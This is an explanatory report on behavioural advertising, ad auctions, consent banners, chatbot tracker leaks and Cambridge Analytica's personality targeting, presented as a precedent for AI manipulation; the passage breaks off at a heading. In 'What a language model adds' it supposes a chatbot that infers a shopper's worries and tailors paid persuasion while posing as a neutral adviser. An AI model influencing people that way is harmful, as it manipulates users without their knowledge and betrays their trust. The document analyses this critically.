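# Surveillance-based advertising as a precedent for data-driven manipulation by AI systems

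## How behavioural advertising works, and when influence becomes manipulation

In behavioural advertising, companies choose which adverts to show a person using records of what that person has done, such as pages read, searches typed, goods bought and places visited. Critics call it surveillance advertising. It pays for free search engines, social networks and video sites, and the best-known companies in the business are Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their services took up 37% of the time spent online in Britain in 2020, according to *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the industry and European law.

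The behavioural advertising industry is a precedent for AI systems because it built the first large systems that record what people do, work out what they are like and test which messages influence them. Companies that run chatbots can now hold similar records, often in people's own words.

Targeted advertising is older than the internet. Magazines sold advertisers access to readers of a particular class or sex, and in the twentieth century marketers borrowed from behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people observably do and gives little weight to what they report about themselves. The web made behaviour easier to observe. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, were at first reluctant to rely on advertising, and wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by it would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". But their investors wanted a profitable business,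 and Google began selling ads. According to Zardiashvili, the ads it targeted by behaviour drew a better response than any other kind it sold.

### From one click to the next advertisement

If a woman reads a review of running shoes on a news site that contains an advertising company's code, the company puts a cookie (a small text file) on her computer and recognises it when she visits another site. Some systems also log how long she pauses while scrolling, how she moves the cursor and how she types. Phones and wearable devices add her location and sometimes signals from her body. Strycharz and Segijn (2025) point out in *Societal Consequences of Data-Driven Advertising* that, with these data, the record now covers much of what people do away from a screen.

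A company uses this record to build a profile of her. The profile holds her actions together with inferences, which are traits and interests that she never stated but that the company worked out from those actions. Zardiashvili's examples of the resulting labels include "surf enthusiast", "dog lover" and someone who recently moved to Hawaii. In a well-known case, the American retail chain Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant. It turned the pattern into a "pregnancy prediction" score and sent booklets about nappies to other customers whose shopping matched.

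European data protection law regulates these practices, and three of its terms recur throughout the subject. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. Consent means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a particular use of those data. Special category data are those the law protects most strictly, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Target's score shows how easily a company can derive special category data from what looks like ordinary personal data, since a pregnancy inferred from a shopping list is a fact about health.

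Next the shoe shop chooses its audience. It can target people labelled "running enthusiast", or people who left a pair of its shoes in an online basket. The second technique, called retargeting, is why some ads seem to follow people from site to site. The shop can also upload the email addresses of past buyers and show ads to them (customer-list targeting), or ask the platform for a "lookalike audience" of strangers who resemble those buyers. The platform's delivery algorithm then selects who within the chosen audience sees the ad.

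An automatic auction then decides which advertiser gets the slot on the page. On the open web, many companies may receive data about the visitor during the auction, while the page is still loading. If the woman later buys the shoes, code on the shop's checkout page reports the sale back, which is called conversion tracking. The advertiser can then adjust its ads, and the standard way to do this is the A/B test, in which different groups see different versions and the advertiser keeps whichever one gets more clicks or sales. Her purchase is also added to her profile, so the next round of targeting starts with more data about her.

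Contextual advertising needs very little of this. An advertiser chooses the ad based on what is on the screen now, such as an article, a search or a conversation, without using the stored history. In Zardiashvili's example, on a rainy afternoon someone in the Netherlands reads an English-language blog about the benefits of running and sees an ad, in English, for waterproof running shoes. The page, the language, the country and the weather are enough to pick that ad. Real campaigns often mix the two approaches, so the distinction is less clear in practice.

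### One auction in numbers

Suppose two advertisers want the same slot, and each pays only if the viewer clicks. Advertiser A, the shoe shop, bids $4 a click, and Advertiser B, which makes a phone game, bids $2. Based on viewers in general, the platform predicts that 1% would click on A's ad and 3% on B's.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
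| A (shoes) | $4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| B (game) | $2 | 3% | 0.06 |

On GoTo.com, an early search engine that sold places in its results, the highest bidder came first, so A would have won. But that rule doesn't account for how often people click, and the platform earns nothing from the 99 in 100 viewers who ignore A's ad. Multiplying the bid by the predicted click rate fixes this, because the product is the most that the platform can expect to earn from one showing. That figure is 6 cents for B and 4 cents for A, so B wins.

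B pays less than its full bid. Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would have tied it with the runner-up. B needs a score of 0.04 to match A, so it pays 0.04 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.33 per click.

Now suppose the platform also has the viewer's profile, which shows that they have read a shoe review and left a pair in a basket. If people with such a record click on shoe ads twice as often as others, A's predicted click rate rises to 2% and its score to 0.08. A wins with the same bid that lost before, and pays 0.06 ÷ 0.02, or $3 a click. The platform's average revenue per showing rises from 4 cents ($1.33 × 3%) to 6 cents ($3 × 2%).

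A more accurate prediction does not always increase the platform's revenue, as it did here. The runner-up's score sets the price, so if the profile had raised B's click rate to 5% and left A's unchanged, B would still have won, but its price per click would have fallen to $0.80 and the platform would still have averaged 4 cents each time it showed the ad. But advertisers with higher predicted response rates generally win the slot more often and at a lower price, so everyone in the auction has a reason to want good predictions.

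The calculation does not include a person's reason for clicking. A doubled click rate is the same number whether the person needs new shoes or is lonely at two in the morning. Philosophers asked whether this difference matters, and what to call it, well before lawyers did.

### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to stay late. She can argue that shoppers are out longer on summer evenings, so late shifts mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she appeals openly to her staff's judgement and leaves them free to refuse. If she threatens to fire them, she is using coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative, though the staff still understand what is happening. If she makes that threat without the power to carry it out,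 she is deceiving them, and Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation.

They define manipulation in general as hidden influence. The manipulator shapes someone's decision without the person being aware of it, and intends the influence to stay hidden. Their test is awareness and has little to do with rationality. Friends who parade martinis in front of someone trying not to drink are tempting that person openly, which may be unkind but is not manipulation. Friends who secretly arrange for that person to come across articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating, even though the result is a better decision.

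In practice, they argue, manipulative practices have three features: they are hidden, they exploit some weakness in how a person makes decisions, and they are targeted at particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary. Targeting makes manipulation worse, because a strategy works better the more closely it fits one person's weaknesses.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need such an explanation if they can rely on their assumptions, and anyone can see roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them so that smokers would switch to drinking, that assumption would be wrong, and the public would rightly feel manipulated on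 finding out.

A rival family of definitions holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this idea is hard to make precise. If "bypass" means that the influence skips deliberation altogether, then only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages qualify, whose powers are mostly myth, while guilt trips and peer pressure do not. If it means any influence other than rational argument, then dressing well for a job interview counts as manipulation. Some philosophers take a middle position, on which manipulation makes the target's deliberation worse without bypassing it entirely.

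Nagging and guilt trips are also a problem for the hidden-influence view, because they are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about the guilt trip either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it departs far from how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". It also leaves out a kind of pressure that a conversational AI system could apply openly.

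### An ordinary advertisement and a troubling one

In an ordinary case of advertising, a travel agency suggests a summer holiday to every reader of a newspaper, with a photograph of a beach. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported a troubling case. It had obtained an internal Facebook document that, it said, described how the company could work out from posts, pictures and activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. Because Facebook disputes the report, the case is useful for testing the definitions but is poor evidence of what the company did.

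The two cases clearly differ on the hidden-influence view. Readers know that the travel ad is an ad, who paid for it and what the agency wants. Few teenagers would know why a particular ad had reached them on a bad evening. That ad is also aimed at them individually and deliberately timed to exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues say such a practice is undoubtedly manipulative and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it.

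The bypassing view does worse because it can't distinguish the two ads. On a strict reading neither is manipulative, since even the teenager still thinks about whether to buy, and on a loose reading both are, since a picture of a beach is no argument for going there. Only the middle position separates them. The photograph leaves a reader as able as before to weigh cost against pleasure, while the other ad is timed to reach the teenager when they are least able to do so.

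The standard objection to the loose reading is that if advertising without arguments is manipulation, then nearly all advertising is, and the word stops being useful. Some critics accept that nearly all advertising is manipulation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described it as "the manipulation of consumer desire". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips drew on a large body of empirical work to argue that critics greatly overrate its power. Regulators long took a middle course, banning false claims but tolerating "puffery", such as Coca-Cola's slogan that it was the real thing. Part of the justification was that people learn to recognise a sales pitch and discount it, an idea marketing researchers later set out as the persuasion knowledge model.

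Personalisation weakens that justification, which depends on people recognising an ad as a sales pitch. Zardiashvili argues that to judge a behavioural ad, someone would have to know that it is personalised, by what criteria, who paid for it and who personalised it, and counts the ad as hidden influence if any of these is missing. By that standard many behavioural ads are manipulative, because the usual notice behind an "ad choices" icon gives little more than broad categories like age and country. This seems to revive the old objection, which Zardiashvili answers by treating manipulativeness as a matter of degree that rises with the likelihood that the ad will exploit a weakness. Hidden targeting raises suspicion about both a holiday ad aimed at people who searched for flights and an ad aimed at people in distress, but the second is much more manipulative because it is more likely to exploit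 a weakness.

Advertising can sometimes exploit a weakness that nobody chose to target. In an example from the thesis, an algorithm finds that a person scrolls like people who are interested in self-help books. Those people have anxiety in common, but no label in the system mentions it, so disclosing every label would not reveal it and the advertiser may never know. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. For Zardiashvili, who follows the philosopher Michael Klenk, it is enough that someone meant to influence the target and was careless about the means. The second standard is more useful for systems that learn by themselves what gets a click, because the first would excuse almost anything that a company deliberately avoided finding out.

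Advertisers don't always need a profile of someone to exploit a weakness. Strycharz and Segijn describe vulnerability as a state that comes and goes with stress, illness or circumstances. They cite a marketing firm which found that women felt less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended advertising beauty products then. Timing ads this way requires no personal data. Contextual advertising is therefore better for privacy, but it can still reach people when they are vulnerable.

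Susser and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from manipulative practices. Manipulation has occurred only if the hidden influence entered someone's decision, whereas a manipulative practice is a strategy that a reasonable person would expect to have that result. A company's internal documents can establish the practice, but showing that it worked requires evidence about the people subjected to it.

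### What a language model adds

Researchers could predict personality from the words people used on social media years before chatbots became common, but they had to build a statistical model for that task. A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can make similar inferences from any text it receives. If the woman with the running shoes types that her knees hurt and her sister's wedding is in June, the model can infer a health problem, a deadline and perhaps a worry about how she will look, without cookies or browsing history.

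A model can also write the ad. An A/B test picks the best of a few finished versions for a large group, but a model can write one for her alone, based on her knees and the wedding. Unlike a banner, it can also reply. If she thinks the shoes are too expensive, it can tell her that cheaper ones wear out sooner, see how she reacts, and try another argument in the next message. The testing and adjusting that used to run across thousands of people can then happen within a single conversation.

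None of this is manipulation by definition. If the shopper knows she is talking to a seller, a truthful answer to her objection is persuasion in Susser and colleagues' sense. The same answer is hidden influence if she believes she is talking to a neutral adviser and the shoe shop has paid for the answer.

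## Real-time bidding and consent banners

The news site with the running-shoe review probably sells its ad space through real-time bidding, an auction in which many companies receive data about the visitor. Europe's main safeguard was a consent banner that asked the visitor first. Many chatbot websites now use the same trackers, and some show the same kind of banner.

### One page load

When the woman opens the review, advertising code on the page contacts an exchange, a company that runs auctions for many publishers. The exchange writes a bid request, a short structured message about the slot and the person who will see it, usually in a common format called OpenRTB. One exchange's documentation, Smaato's *OpenRTB 2.2 Specifications*, requires little more than an ID for the request and a description of the slot, but recommends adding the site, the device and the user. Her request might contain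 the following, with invented values:

| Part of the request | Example | What a bidder learns |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | 300 × 250 pixels | Whether its ad fits |
| Site | Address of the shoe review | What she is reading |
| Device | Phone model, IP address, advertising identifier | Which phone this is |
| Location | Country, city, postcode | Roughly where she is |
| User | The exchange's ID for her and the bidder's own | Which stored profile to open |

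ReklamStore's *Tech Specs for OpenRTB Demand Partners* include fields for the user's city and postcode. The user IDs matter more, because they let the bidder find its own profile of the user in time to bid. The exchange and the bidder identify the user by different cookies, so they match the two in advance. Under Google's *OpenRTB Integration* guide, publishers can send their own scrambled ID if third-party cookies and device identifiers are unavailable. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2019), warned that bidders may also see which websites a person has visited and what health condition they have been looking up.

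Each bidder, usually software acting for many advertisers, has a fraction of a second to respond. The exchange picks the best bid and the winner's ad loads, often with code that sets another cookie. On Smaato, the winner by default pays a price set by the runner-up's bid, as in the shoe shop's auction, though many exchanges have since switched to charging winners their full bid.

Bidders that lose an auction don't get to show an ad, but they have already received the bid request, and no technical barrier stops them from keeping it. *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), published by the FTC, America's consumer protection regulator, describes a data broker that bought location data from other brokers and gathered it from ad auctions. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it had lost, although the exchanges' rules prohibited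 using the data for anything except advertising. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2025, bans the company from collecting data from exchanges except to take part in auctions. The agency had never before alleged that collecting exchange data for other purposes was unfair.

Some exchanges remove identifying data from bid requests when users opt out. The MediaGrid, for example, removes the IP address and advertising identifier of users who have opted out under European or Californian law, according to its *Device Object* page. This makes users harder to recognise, but it only works if every company in the chain passes on their choice.

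### Counting the broadcasts

*The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), estimated that these requests go out 747 times a day for the average person in the United States and 376 times a day in Europe. In Germany, the rate was about one request for every minute a person spent online. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about Americans. ICCL also linked auction data to the profiling of Black Lives Matter protesters and to the outing of a gay Catholic priest who used the dating app Grindr.

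ICCL based its counts on 30 days of industry figures and compared them with population. It kept the source confidential, so outsiders can't check the figures. Silicon UK's *UK Web Users’ Data ‘Shared 987 Times Per Day’* attributes them to a feed that Google makes available to the industry. ICCL considers its figures low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon.

The American average is also rough because it is the unweighted mean of the figures for the states and Washington, D.C., so Wyoming counts for as much as California. Dividing ICCL's total of 294 billion broadcasts a day by about 332 million Americans gives nearly 890 per person. A broadcast also doesn't correspond to one ad shown, because a publisher can offer the same slot on several exchanges. It is safest to say only that there are hundreds of broadcasts per person per day.

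### The consent framework in court

European law generally requires consent before a company puts a tracking cookie on someone's device. A news site can hardly ask for consent separately for each of several hundred ad companies, so in 2018 the industry's trade association, IAB Europe, launched the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). Under the TCF, a banner lists purposes and companies, and software encodes the visitor's answers in a "TC String". The string is sent with the bid request, and the framework's rules require each recipient to obey it, but a company that ignores it still has the data in the request.

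In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the TCF broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The authority led the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. It held that the TC String was personal data, that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it, and that the banners told people too little for their consent to be valid. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to produce a plan to fix the framework.

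IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, arguing in essence that it had only written a standard for others to use. The Market Court put questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 that the TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also ruled that an association that decides with its members how and why to record consent can be a joint controller, which means it shares responsibility for those data. Under the ruling, the association isn't automatically responsible for what companies do with the data afterwards.

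In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but it reached many of the same conclusions and kept the fine. It rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for processing in the auctions. The judgment concerned only an earlier version of the framework and the association that ran it, so it was narrower than ICCL's announcement that tracking-based advertising had no legal basis across Europe. The auctions continued. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people refuse consent with one click, barring sites from asking again for six months, and eventually having browsers send their choice automatically.

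### How much the banner decides

Even a lawful banner can steer people's choices. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the banners on popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met what they took to be the minimum legal requirements. They then showed different designs to 40 people through a browser extension. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page made no difference to consent.

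Forty people is a small sample, but a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German website for more than 80,000 visitors. The banner's position affected how many people interacted with it, and highlighted buttons and preselected boxes strongly affected what they chose. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if the site preselected no boxes.

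Consent rates are therefore poor evidence of what people want. If the same visitors give such different answers depending on where a button is, a high acceptance rate reflects the designer's choices at least as much as the visitors' preferences. A missing "reject" button may not even count as manipulation under the hidden-influence definition, since it works by making refusal tedious, and anyone can see that refusing takes more clicks.

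### What the data are worth

Much of the data that companies buy and sell is not very accurate. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 data brokers. Advertisers who buy such an audience pay extra to reach people to whom the broker has given a particular label, such as "men". Compared with choosing people at random, the labels improved the chance of finding someone with a single desired trait by 0% to 77%, depending on the trait. The researchers concluded that, given the extra cost, these audiences were often not worth buying except for expensive ad placements.

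Estimates of what tracking earns for publishers differ widely. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) analysed sales at one large American media company and found that having a visitor's cookie raised revenue by only about 4%. But *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less than comparable ads. Neither study randomly assigned people to tracking, and people who opt out may differ from others in ways that matter to advertisers.

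The best evidence on the value of tracking data to advertisers is a randomised experiment covering more than 70,000 of them on Facebook and Instagram. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues compared ads that Meta delivered with and without data from other websites and apps. The median cost of gaining a customer who would not have bought without the ad was about $38 with the data and would rise to about $50 without it. One of the researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the study's design stronger than that of the publisher studies.

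These results are compatible because a broker's label is a guess about who someone is, while the data in the Meta experiment include records of what people did, such as buying something. Such records are worth paying for, and conversion tracking supplies them. Chatbot prompts may be even more useful for some purposes, because people often say directly what they need.

### Google's abandoned alternative

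Google tried to keep targeted advertising while reducing the flow of personal data. Its Privacy Sandbox, announced in 2019, moved some of the work into the Chrome browser. Chrome would sort a person's browsing into broad topics and show advertisers only a few of them, run some ad auctions on the person's device, and add statistical noise to sales reports. Google planned to block third-party cookies in Chrome once the tools were ready.

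In mid-2024 Google decided to keep third-party cookies, and in October 2025 it announced the retirement of most of its Privacy Sandbox. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites every week for six months. They found that use of most of the tools was already low and falling before the announcement. By early 2026, 265 organisations had enrolled to use the restricted tools, but many never used them at scale. Three-quarters of websites still set third-party cookies.

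The most likely explanation is that ad companies had little reason to rebuild a system that worked for them once the cookies were staying. Another problem was that the browser's topics, collected over time, could help re-identify people, as earlier researchers had shown. Google's own domains also started the vast majority of the in-browser auctions. Britain's competition regulator had supervised the project since 2022 because it feared Google would gain an advantage over its rivals.

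### The same trackers on chatbot sites

With the cookies still in place, any company building a website could use the standard tracking tools, including the makers of chatbots. Three research groups tested chatbots for this tracking in 2026. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and searched the outgoing traffic for the prompt, the chat's address and the user's name and email, in plain or scrambled form. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) ran tests from the eastern United States on 42 chatbots, 17 of them specialised in health, law or education. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) at the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks tested nine leading services and also varied the cookie choice.

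| Study | Tested | Cookie choice | What went to other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | Not varied | Chat links or IDs from 15; readable conversation text to Microsoft's Clarity from 3 |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | Accepted | Chat titles from 21; exact prompts from 9 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 websites, 8 Android apps | Ignored, rejected or accepted | Chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots from 6 websites and 3 apps |

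Most of this seems to be accidental. On a shop's website, a tracker reports the title and address of each page, such as "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site gives each conversation its own page and usually bases the title on the user's prompt. If the woman asks about her sore knees, the title might be "Knee pain when running", and the tracker reports it in the same way.

Bekos and colleagues confirmed this with a modified browser that logged what each script read before it sent anything. On eight of the nine sites they examined this way, trackers read the page title through the browser's standard function. All nine sites exposed the title when the user went back to an earlier chat, which a test with a single prompt would miss. You.com put the whole prompt in the page address. Clarity, which records visits so developers can replay them, could pick up whatever text was on the screen. Jazlan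 and colleagues found that Clarity received both the pregnancy question and part of the reply about pharmacies on ChatOn.

Specialised services also leaked conversation data. One health chatbot passed on a prompt about feeling anxious and sleeping badly, and legal chatbots passed on questions about immigration status. In 15 of the 21 services where Bekos and colleagues found leaks, a single company received both conversation data and the user's email address, sometimes in scrambled form. In several of those cases the researchers saw no shared identifier, so the company would have had to connect the two by other means, such as the IP address. AI Lawyer made this easier by sending the chat title and the email together to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

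The studies disagree about how many services are free of third-party trackers, partly because they define "third party" differently. Jazlan and colleagues found no third parties on Gemini, Meta AI or Duck.ai, while Oliveira and colleagues found at least one advertising or tracking service on all nine services they studied, including Gemini and Meta AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that the IMDEA team counted Google's advertising and analytics tools as third parties even on Google's own chatbot. When a Gemini user's data go to Google Analytics, the data stay within Google but still reach an analytics system.

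### What rejecting cookies changed

In the IMDEA tests, run in Spain in May 2026, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies, according to Rijo. This figure may overstate the problem, because some of these services may only report errors, and an active service does not necessarily receive anything about the conversation.

LeakyLM, an earlier report from IMDEA that covers four chatbots, gives more detail on which flows stopped:

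- On Grok, rejecting cookies stopped the trackers of Meta and TikTok, but Google Analytics still received the chat's title and link.
- On ChatGPT, Google Analytics received the title and link for logged-in users of the free version, whatever they chose.
- On Claude, rejection stopped Meta's tracker and the forwarding of data to eleven advertising and analytics services. Intercom, which supplies the customer-support window, still received the user's email and the chat's link. Claude's settings blocked the chat title from the forwarded data.
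- Perplexity sent email addresses and chat links to the monitoring company Datadog regardless of the choice. It had dropped Meta's tracker in April 2026, days after users filed a class action.

Some of this forwarding ran directly between company servers, so an ad blocker in the browser could not stop it.

How much a leaked link reveals depends on who can open it. Grok made guest chats public by default, and when a user shared a conversation, TikTok's tracker could receive the address of a screenshot and some of the text. The IMDEA team had no evidence that any tracking company had read conversations this way. In *LeakyLM*, a reply named after the report, the blogger ndurner objected that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have given trackers access to the content through a link. This is a fair correction to the more alarming readings. For ChatGPT and Claude, the link identified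 a conversation but didn't give access to it, although a title sent with the link could still reveal the subject.

Private chat modes did better than banners in one test, in which Jazlan and colleagues tried them on seven services and saw no conversation content or identity reach a third party. But LeakyLM reports that private mode did not prevent the transfers it describes, so users can't rely on private modes everywhere.

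While Bekos and colleagues were still conducting their study, the makers of ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation data, although OpenAI separately runs conversion tracking for its own advertisers. TheLawGPT changed one tracker's settings after the researchers wrote to it. Chatbot companies could also keep prompts out of page titles and web addresses, which would protect every user whatever they chose on the consent banner.

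## Cambridge Analytica and targeting by personality

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that said it could work out voters' personalities from their online data and use the results to change votes. It closed in May 2018, two months after newspapers reported how it had obtained data from Facebook. By then, researchers had shown that they could predict personality from Facebook likes, though only roughly. The evidence that matching ads to people's personalities affects their behaviour is weaker, and there is no good evidence that the firm swung an election.

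### Predicting traits from likes

From 2007, a Facebook app called myPersonality offered users real psychological tests, and many let researchers see their profiles. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers. They recorded which of nearly 56,000 things, such as bands and television shows, each person had liked. They then reduced these likes to 100 broad patterns of taste and fitted a formula that predicted each trait from those patterns. They measured accuracy by predicting the traits of people whose data they had left out of the fitting.

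Given two random people, one from each group, the model could tell Black from white Americans 95% of the time, gay from straight men 88% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. This doesn't mean that it would correctly identify 88% of gay men. According to their profiles, 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. Suppose a company set the model to label four in five men in each group correctly, which is roughly what a score of 88% allows. Out of 1,000 men, it would find 34 of the 43 who are gay but also label about 190 straight men as gay, so only about 15% of the men it labelled gay would be gay.

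Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries. Avoiding obviously revealing pages therefore gives users little protection.

The researchers compared their personality predictions with questionnaire scores. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, was 0.43 for openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention) and 0.40 for extraversion. When people took the openness questionnaire twice, the scores correlated at only 0.50, so for that trait the likes were almost as informative as the questionnaire.

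*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported that, among 86,220 volunteers, a computer's predictions correlated with personality scores at 0.56 and friends' judgements at 0.49. The University of Cambridge reported that the computer needed ten Facebook likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to be more accurate than a friend and 300 to be more accurate than a spouse.

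Later results were more modest. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait, from a meta-analysis of many studies. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. Predictions this rough reveal little about one voter, but advertisers can still use them to select a large audience with a higher share of extraverts or introverts.

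### How the data reached the firm

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data through a different app. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a company called Global Science Research, which supplied the app, according to DIGIT. A few hundred thousand people took the app's personality quiz. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, most of whom had never heard of the quiz. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* puts the number of people whose data was exposed at up to 87 million. Most of them were in the United States.

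The firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised its success at moving voters from one candidate to another. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes the method as inferring traits people had not disclosed and writing messages that exploited their particular vulnerabilities. This is psychological targeting, and if it worked as Nix said, it would be manipulation under most definitions philosophers have proposed. The idea closely resembled Kosinski's research, but according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he now teaches, he never worked for the firm.

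### Matched and mismatched ads

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether such targeting works. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their likes. For example, people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, and people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverts.

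In their largest experiment, the researchers advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for extraverts, based on words like "active" and "talkative", and five for introverts, based on words like "quiet" and "reserved". Some women in each audience saw ads that matched their personality, and others saw ads meant for the opposite one. A second experiment did the same for a crossword app, using openness instead of extraversion. In the third, the researchers promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience and compared the company's standard text, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

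| Product and outcome | People reached | Rate with mismatched or standard ad | Rate with matched ad | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 3,129,993 | 10 per 100,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 54% |
| Crossword app, installs | 84,176 | 507 per 100,000 | 661 per 100,000 | 30% |
| Puzzle game, installs | 534,250 | 324 per 100,000 | 374 per 100,000 | 15% |

The gains were large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. For the beauty retailer, matching ads to personality produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached and made no difference to clicks. Matching raised clicks by more than a third for the crossword app and by about 30% for the game. In the crossword experiment, the gain in installs came mainly from people low in openness.

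The comparison also makes the technique look more effective than it is. The first two experiments compared matched ads with ads written for the opposite personality, which few advertisers would choose. The third compared them with an ordinary ad and found the smallest relative gain.

### Who saw which ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. The researchers chose the audiences, but the delivery algorithm selected who within each audience saw which ad, favoring people likely to respond. The women who saw a matched ad may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one.

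Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, and that regular customers buy at a rate of 40 per 100,000 and everyone else at 8. If the algorithm shows the matched ad to a group with 20% regular customers and the mismatched ad to a group with 5%, the matched ad will produce about 14 purchases per 100,000 people and the mismatched ad about 10. These rates are close to the real result, but the difference between them comes entirely from who saw each ad.

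In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors accepted that delivery algorithms can distort field studies in general, but argued that this was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The design gives them some support. Each ad sold more to the audience it was written for, so the explanation can't simply be that one ad was better or that one audience was keener to buy. But the algorithm could still have found different kinds of buyers for each pairing of ad and audience. Braun and Schwartz (2021) make the same point about A/B tests on targeted platforms, which mix the effect of an ad with the algorithm's choice of who sees it.

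The experiments are therefore suggestive, and the true effect of matching could be smaller than the table implies. Sharp and colleagues went further and read the findings as evidence against psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disputed that reading in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

### What the British investigation found

None of these experiments involved Cambridge Analytica. The most detailed official account of the firm's work came from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, which had been investigating the political use of personal data since 2017. In October 2020 it reported its remaining findings in a letter to a parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020). The firm's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", as quoted in the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data*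 (2020). The ICO also stood by its earlier view that the firm was "not involved in the EU referendum campaign", as City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* reported.

Some headlines went too far in treating this as an acquittal. The regulator also found poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the firm had kept trading, DIGIT reported. According to MediaPost's *Big Dada*, the regulator did not examine the firm's role in the 2016 American election, in which Donald Trump's campaign was a client. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was narrow and ignored a recent television report about the Trump campaign's attempts to deter African Americans from voting.

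The findings undermine Cambridge Analytica's marketing claims more than they undermine the case against its conduct. The firm's methods were ordinary and are unlikely to have had very large effects, but it had misused people's data whether or not its ads worked.

### Measuring political ads

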